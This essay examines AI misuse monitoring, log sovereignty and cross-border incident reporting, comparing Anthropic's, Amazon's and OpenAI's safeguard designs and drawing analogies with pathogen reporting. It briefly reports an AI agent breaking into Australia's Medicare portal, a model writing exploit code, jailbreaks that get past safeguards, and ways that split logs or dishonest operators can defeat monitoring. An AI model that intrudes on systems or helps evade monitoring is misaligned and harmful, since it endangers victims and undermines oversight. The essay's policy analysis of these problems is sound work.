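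Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when it published *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and held discussions with every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep its activity logs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately.

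Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention. For some months, Anthropic therefore did without the monitoring across those customers' requests that it had called necessary in June. It presumably judged that a vetted bank posed little risk, and it kept its checks on individual requests. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

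The system opened as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). When the software detects a possible pattern of misuse, it creates a "Safety Case", a notice that the customer can retrieve from its own storage or load into its security software. Pogorelec reports that this notice contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and all the data stay in its environment. Support for Microsoft's service was still to come.

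The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and Anthropic has extended it to each new model of this class, most recently Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data are in the customer's storage. Yet Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations even under a zero-retention arrangement, and has not made clear whether this applies to the new system.

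### Amazon's European terms

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, and have no account with the developers themselves. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, part of AWS's European documentation, Amazon stores all traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what the software flags. Amazon does not share the stored prompts and outputs with the models' developers. For most OpenAI models, it stores only flagged traffic. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention until 31 December 2026.

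The records can still leave the customer's country. If a customer lets Amazon process requests in other regions, Amazon stores each record in the region that handled the request. Amazon may also e-mail the address on the account to ask a customer to explain a suspected violation, and it can suspend customers who do not answer. But an urgent question could sit in that inbox for as long as OpenAI's warning sat in Services Australia's.

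| | Anthropic's 30-day rule, direct use | Amazon's European terms, Fable 5 and 5.1 | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs, over a rolling window |
| Where | With Anthropic | With Amazon, in the region that handled the request | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
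| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers may use their own | Customer keys planned | The customer | The customer |
| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | Amazon | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read the text | Approved Anthropic reviewers, after a flag | Amazon staff, after a flag | The customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer |

Willing points out that where logs are stored is a separate question from how long they are kept. A provider can promise to delete every prompt and still hold usage records in a country whose courts can demand them. A customer can also keep its logs in its own account on a foreign cloud company's servers. A government that wanted full control would have to consider who runs the servers as well as who holds the encryption keys.

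### An invented example with three logs

Suppose monitoring software raises an alarm when it can link 40 suspicious requests to one source. In a single month, someone makes 60 such requests, all aimed at the same hospital's network, but three companies each hold 20 of them in their own logs.

A program that could read all three logs would count 60 and raise the alarm. If each company's program reads only its own log, each counts 20, which is half the threshold, and none raises an alarm even though all three are working correctly.

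The companies can fix this without pooling their logs or sharing any prompts. Each could send a coordinator a label and a count, such as "target H, 20 requests". The coordinator adds the counts, gets 60 and raises the alarm. This works only if all three companies use the same label for the same target. If one labels requests by the hospital's internet address and another by the customer's account number, the coordinator has no reason to add their counts.

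Companies that share counts are analysing their data at source, much like in the Africa Group's Federated Model for virus sequences. The counts would alert the companies that there was something to look for, but they would still have to check their logs, because counts do not show the coordinator what the attacker asked for.

### False alarms and the cost to privacy

Shared counts also add up innocent requests. A security consultant hired to test the hospital's defences might make 15 suspicious requests through each of the same three companies. She would stay below the threshold in each log, but her combined total of 45 would exceed it. Lowering the threshold to 20 would catch the attacker without sharing, but it would also flag everyone who makes 20 such requests for a good reason, including many security staff.

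Serious misuse is rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider monitors a million accounts and ten belong to attackers. If its software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other accounts, somebody has to review about 1,009 alarms to find the nine real ones.

Under the new systems, the people who review alerts work for the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated firms that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. This helps a bank, whose security team knows which consultants the bank has hired and can clear them in minutes, but it may burden a small hospital with no such team. And if OpenAI suspends an account because of a signal it cannot read, the customer may have to hand over its conversations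 to prove its innocence, which is the disclosure it wanted to avoid.

Storing everything centrally creates risks even when nobody at the provider misuses the data. Thieves can steal stored legal advice and medical notes, and courts can demand them. In May 2025 an American court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their chats.

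Shared counts expose much less information, but they still expose some. A label that points to a person lets the coordinator build a record of that person's activity at several companies, and sending it abroad could fall under the data transfer laws. Cryptographic methods can add up numbers from several parties so that the coordinator sees only the total. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned such a method in its announcement.

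### When the alert goes to the party responsible

Alerting the customer works well if a thief has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer is a victim and wants to know. It works less well if the customer's own agent has broken into someone else's system, because the customer then has to decide whether to admit it and may fear fines or a lawsuit. OpenAI, facing the same decision about its own agent, took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Alerting the customer does not work at all if the customer intended the damage.

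OpenAI's design partly addresses this problem. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act against a customer that ignores or hides the full alert. It did not explain in its preview how it would treat a customer that was itself suspected of misuse.

Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that flags go to the customer, whose "people take it from there". It did not explain what happens if those people are responsible for the misuse, or whether Anthropic gets its own record of each flag. Customers are supposed to report back, according to Abdullahi, but a dishonest one would not. Anthropic still checks every request as it arrives and enforces its usage rules on all traffic.

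The risk is limited because both systems are only for eligible businesses. Ordinary consumer accounts, and companies that Anthropic has not approved, remain under the usual monitoring. A large bank is an unlikely front for a hacking group. But how each AI company chooses these customers will matter more as more organisations, including government bodies, qualify.

The other weak point is detecting links between customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the dangers, and Anthropic argues that detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts". Neither company said in its announcement whether the software compares logs from different customers or only from different accounts within one customer. Anthropic could in principle run one program over many customers' stored logs, if their contracts allow it. It cannot do so where Amazon or Google runs the monitoring and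 the data never reach Anthropic. An attack that involved a Bedrock customer and a direct customer of Anthropic would leave traces in two places, like the requests in the invented example.

The new systems also leave the developer with little to tell a victim. An alert that reads "cyber misuse, high severity" is enough to suspend an account, but it does not identify the hospital under attack or the machines involved, details that only the customer has. Reporting deadlines also become less effective, because they may not start to run until the customer chooses to tell the developer what happened.

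A contract could fix much of this. The customer could agree to confirm or dismiss each serious alert within a day, and to send the victim's name and the network indicators if the attack is real. The developer would pass these on without reading the conversations. A bank would probably accept such terms, because it already has to report many kinds of incidents. The developer would also need its own record of each alert, so that it would notice if the customer didn't respond.

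### National clouds

In a national cloud, a government or a company it trusts controls the data centres so that foreigners cannot reach the data. Amazon, for example, runs a European Sovereign Cloud where, according to its documentation, services may differ from the standard terms. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models on a customer's premises with no internet connection. There, the developer cannot receive even the category and severity of an alert unless someone physically takes that information off the premises.

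The three logs in the invented example could also belong to three countries. Each national operator could monitor its own customers thoroughly, perhaps better than a distant developer could, and still miss an attack whose traces are spread across all three logs. Sharing counts under a common label would help here too. The records would stay in their own countries, and each government could inspect exactly what was shared.

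Governments might agree to this for fraud and extortion, which most of them want to stop, but they are less likely to agree for spying. Anthropic could detect the Chinese state-linked group that spied with Claude Code because the group was using Anthropic's own service. If such a group used a model in a cloud that its own government ran, the alert would go to an operator that answers to the same state, and no technical design for analysis at source can force an unwilling operator to pass it on.

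However, a national cloud does not always cut the developer off from the logs. A country could require that logs stay on its territory and still let the developer's software read them there, as a bank does under Anthropic's system. A law that only requires local storage would allow this, but one that also bars all foreign access would not, so access rules matter far more for misuse monitoring than where the logs are stored.

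### Models that people run themselves

Some developers publish a model's weights, as OpenAI has done with its gpt-oss models, so that anybody can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then gets no prompts, alerts or counts, and cannot suspend a user. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the gpt-oss models too, but its rule for storing flagged traffic for other OpenAI models does not cover them.

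Governments that worry about foreign control can get the most complete data sovereignty available by running a downloaded model on their own servers. If a health ministry does this, no foreign company can see patient records or switch the service off, but the ministry also holds the only logs. If the ministry's own AI agent breaks into a system abroad, the evidence is complete and well preserved, but nobody outside the ministry knows it exists. Any duty to report would have to fall on the organisation that runs the model, because the developer has no record of the incident.

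Misuse by individuals is harder to see. The first sign may be the damage, so detection falls to the victims, the companies that host their servers, and the police who later examine a suspect's computer. They may not be able to tell that AI was involved. National response teams can still exchange technical indicators, because these do not depend on any AI provider's logs.

Developers can do some checks before release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test can show whether a model is safe enough to give away, but not what people later do with it. If somebody finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but each person with a copy must choose to install it.

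## How far the pathogen record applies to AI

The pessimistic view is that data sovereignty will split the monitoring of AI incidents along national lines. If many governments run downloaded models or keep their logs in national clouds, attacks that touch several countries will be harder to spot. Some writers instead see sovereignty claims as demands for better terms, which a negotiated deal can meet. Others stress company secrecy and weak detection, which would be problems whatever governments claimed.

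### Will sovereignty split surveillance?

On 19 December 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the world must prevent "fragmented AI spheres", a phrase pessimists often quote. In the UN transcript, it comes straight after a warning about "AI haves and have nots". Guterres was talking about unequal access and scattered rules, and he mentioned neither data localization nor incident reports. His speech supports a bargain over access at least as well as it supports the pessimists.

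Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, come closer to the pessimistic view. They complain that the EU, the United States, China, Britain and Singapore are moving in different directions, and they want an international AI agency. Russia warned against West-led rules at the 2024 meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, which suggests how hard it would be to create one.

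The pessimists' best argument is a technical one, that nobody can combine logs that each country keeps at home. Sovereignty claims over viruses have not fragmented disease surveillance in this way. Only Indonesia declared an embargo, and Zimbabwe and Ghana rejected the American specimen terms without objecting to their duty to report outbreaks. But disease surveillance still works well when one country's data is missing because the virus usually turns up somewhere else, whereas a hacker's prompts exist only in the logs of the services he used. The pessimists are therefore probably right about pattern detection, though companies could recover some of that ability by sharing counts.

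### Can a bargain meet the claims?

In a July 2026 paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher models his bargain on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global system and left other banking rules to each country. His binding rules for states would likewise cover only loss of control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations that also show exceptional capabilities. He notes that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives, and he expects most states to insist on access in return.

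The pathogen record gives some support to Stauffacher's view that sovereignty claims can be bids for better terms. According to Zambia's minister, the country signed its health deal with the United States after negotiators dropped the specimen clauses. But some claims are meant to protect a country's data and services, not to win better terms. Stauffacher describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026, which disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. A government that keeps its hospital records at home for fear of such outages, or of foreign spies, will not send them abroad in exchange for a better AI model.

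Stauffacher also warns that poorer countries have seen this kind of bargain before. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and many in the Global South think that richer countries never properly delivered it. He concludes that access must be real, funded and early. However, his own plan doesn't say that states must warn each other in return.

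### Company secrecy and weak detection

Gomez and colleagues make the most developed case that detection is the main problem. In their account, reporting rules depend on agreed definitions, which in turn depend on data that somebody can observe. A rule that relies on data nobody holds will never trigger a report. *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), an allAfrica analysis by Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, likewise blames the continent's weakness on a lack of readiness. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information and incident reports ranked second in importance, and they describe this as a task of building trusted channels between AI companies and governments. If such channels are still missing within countries,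 data sovereignty can hardly be the main reason that warnings fail to cross borders.

OpenAI's month of silence over the Medicare portal fits this view. But the public cases of 2026 are a skewed sample, since most came from developers' own tests. If a company held back a warning because its lawyers feared a privacy fine, there would be little public trace of it. AI companies could be as cautious as the domain sellers were when the GDPR took effect. A company that wants to stay silent could also use data law as a respectable excuse.

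Company secrecy and weak detection therefore explain the delays to date better than sovereignty does. That could change as customers and governments take control of the logs.

### Testing the comparison

| | Outbreak | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Governments and their laboratories | A few companies and, increasingly, their customers |
| Commercial value to others | High, because vaccine makers need the virus or its sequence | Usually low, though rivals would like to see logs and safeguards |
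| Who suffers first | Usually the country that must report | Often a different country |
| Use in an attack | Possible, with a specialist laboratory | Sometimes immediate, with an ordinary account |
| Independent detection | Likely once the virus travels | Likely for some break-ins, unlikely for private conversations |

The first row makes the biggest difference. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) discusses Anthropic's September threat report, which includes case studies of misuse involving Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali. Anthropic, an American company, holds much of the evidence about them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised to show the US government its threat reports before publication and to notify American officials of significant misuse, but it made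 no similar promise there to the countries where the harm occurs. Such a promise would sometimes be wrong, because the culprits in the threat report included state propaganda institutions, and telling their governments first would warn the attackers.

A country without AI developers also has little to bargain with. Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, had leverage because manufacturers abroad needed her country's viruses to make vaccines. Few companies need evidence of a cyberattack on a Ghanaian hospital to make their products. Ghana could still offer forensic evidence from its networks, help from its police and its signature on a treaty. Other governments would find these useful, but withholding them would put little pressure on a company in California.

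Reciprocity is also weaker for AI. Any country can have an outbreak, so each government gains when all the others promise to report theirs. Under an AI reporting treaty, the United States and China would send most of the warnings about developers' systems. They would get some benefit in return, because their own hospitals and companies are also targets, but they can expect to give more than they receive. The nuclear accident treaty is a closer match, because its burden falls mainly on countries with reactors.

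Reports can help attackers in both fields, but a method for bypassing an AI model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") is much easier to use than a virus sequence because anyone with an account can try it at once. But a developer can block the method for everyone who uses its hosted service, whereas nobody can recall a published genome. An AI alert should therefore go out quickly without the method, which can follow once the developer has blocked it.

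Other countries detected the MERS virus and Omicron independently, and Transluce traced some of OpenAI's agents from outside the company. But when someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, nobody outside the service sees the exchange. Press reports are a poor substitute for direct detection. Abraham and colleagues compared press-based records of self-driving-car incidents with the collision reports that California requires. They concluded that statistical models built on press-based counts were inadequate for judging risk unless experts interpreted them.

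The largest difference may be speed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against borrowing too much from traditional emergencies, because an AI failure could spread through connected networks in minutes. A 24-hour reporting deadline would not contain such a failure, but it could still help countries that the failure had not yet reached, and those that, like Australia in June, had been hit without knowing it.

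### What could play the part of vaccines

Countries can get some benefits of incident reporting without negotiating for them. In June 2026 Anthropic built a filter that stopped one newly reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and every customer of the hosted model got it at once. Help in finding and fixing flaws in a country's own software before attackers use them is scarcer.

The nearest thing to a vaccine supply is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to its strongest models for finding such flaws. It began in April with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, and the Free Press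 Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* reported that India was among them. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools, so 200 members would be at most one in a thousand of them.

The comparison with vaccines understates the benefit in one way, because a dose protects one person, while a Glasswing partner's repair to a widely used program makes everyone who installs the update safer. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws now takes longer than finding them. Many countries may therefore gain more from engineers who install updates than from access to the model. The need appears to be large in Africa. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment, which draws on information from 36 countries, linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent, and reported losses rose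 from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, according to allAfrica.

Computing power is a harder benefit to deliver. Stauffacher suggests regional centres that several countries share, but he warns that donated hardware is useless without electricity, network connections and engineers. Help with testing would cost less. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Most governments have no comparable body, and regular access to such test results would help them judge which models to trust without giving anyone a new means of attack.

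### Who is left out

Companies choose who gets early access to new models, but their home governments can overrule them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the United States barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. That month, OpenAI also limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026).

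These decisions make foreign access look unreliable. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes anxiety among middle powers and argues that they are stronger working together. Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, considers what such models mean for access and institutional capacity. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, argues for African AI that runs on a worker's own phone and that nobody in Washington can switch off. This is a sensible response to the June order, but no developer could monitor those users for misuse. Export controls meant to improve security could therefore leave fewer logs for anyone to check.

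Chinese models with downloadable weights are an important alternative, and Stauffacher counts on them as a channel for access. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. If the final rules keep these exceptions, most poorer countries will lose little at first. But Beijing would gain a say over future releases, so a country that switched from American to Chinese models would still depend on a foreign government's permission.

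### Proposals for an international system

Truby holds a UNESCO chair at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an op-ed first published in *TIME*, he proposes a United Nations system built from existing rules. He wants governments to agree in advance on a definition of an AI emergency, a severity scale and a global coordinator. Each country would have a contact point that answers day and night, with authenticated radio as a fallback. He bases the plan on disaster law research that he called "upcoming", and the op-ed only sketches the legal argument. He later made a similar case about superintelligent AI, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

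Truby thinks governments can do this without a complicated new institution, whereas Chesterman and Hall want an agency. The historical evidence supports starting with what exists. Chatham House (2026) studied government responses to crises including Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, and found that rules made after a crisis work best when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring already in place. Governments may refuse a treaty until something terrible happens, but they can set up contact points and agree on formats now.

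A short mandatory alert would include what happened, when, which model was involved and whom to call. Truby's definition is too narrow because it covers only events that exceed any single country's capacity to cope. Australia could cope with the Medicare break-in but still needed to know about it. His suggestion that governments act when they suspect AI involvement is better, since alerts would not have to wait for a completed assessment, as they do under the IHR. This could cause a flood of false alarms, but a short list of events that always require an alert and an easy way to withdraw one would limit it.

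A more serious objection is that the countries with the leading developers may never accept the duty. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China is adding AI to its national emergency planning but was still developing its warning arrangements. The United States has rejected even modest changes to the IHR. Middle powers could begin without either country by passing identical laws that require any company selling AI services in their markets to warn whichever country its system harms. When Grok produced sexual deepfakes, xAI blocked them only where they were illegal, which Just Security attributed to the lack of a coordinated standard. Identical laws in twenty countries would leave companies less room to vary their response by country, but they would not apply to a developer that sells nothing there.

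Whoever receives the alerts should also be able to act on unofficial reports, as the WHO does under Article 9 of the IHR. Such reports can mislead. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports, published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A rival company or a hostile state could also plant a false story. The WHO handles this risk by treating a rumour as a reason to ask questions. An AI coordinator could likewise ask the developer to search its logs and reply within a day. Where the customer holds the logs, this would work less well unless the customer had the same duty to answer.

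Of the proposals, the disease record most clearly supports protection from penalties. The June export controls are the AI counterpart of the Omicron travel bans. The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had reason to play the problem down, says that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Fortune (2026) quoted the commerce secretary as saying that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Even if Anthropic understated the problem, a company that watched a competitor lose its newest product for over two weeks might hesitate to report a similar finding.

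No government should promise to ignore a danger because somebody reported it honestly, but governments can encourage honest reporting without making that promise. Aviation investigators look into near misses under a no-blame principle, as Gomez and colleagues note, and regulators can protect the contents of a report while still punishing recklessness that they prove by other means. Restrictions on a model could also require published evidence, much as Article 43 of the IHR requires for travel bans. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily attackers can use it and how easily they can find it. Such a scale would help officials respond in proportion if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

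Analyzing logs at source would let them stay where they are, but it depends on operators being willing to report what they find. A coordinator could catch some careless operators by planting harmless test attacks and checking whether the warnings arrive, but this would not expose an operator that reports the tests and hides real attacks.

The last proposal is to give countries access in return for joining. The PIP Framework is a limited precedent, because it delivered money and contracts but there is no clear proof that countries shared more viruses. The AI version also raises a safety problem, because a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In June Anthropic said that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities. It released Fable 5 a week later with much stricter filters, and the US government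 restricted the model within days.

A country can benefit from a dangerous model without holding it, however. A trusted laboratory could run the model on the software that Ghana's hospitals use, then send back fixes and engineers to install them. Companies could commit a fixed share of such scanning in advance, as flu vaccine makers do with their vaccines. Ten per cent of Glasswing's credits would provide up to $10 million of scanning for countries with no members in the programme. This help should not depend on a country first supplying evidence, since many of the countries that need it most have little. In return, recipient countries could adopt the reporting rules, staff a contact point and let their response teams share what they find.
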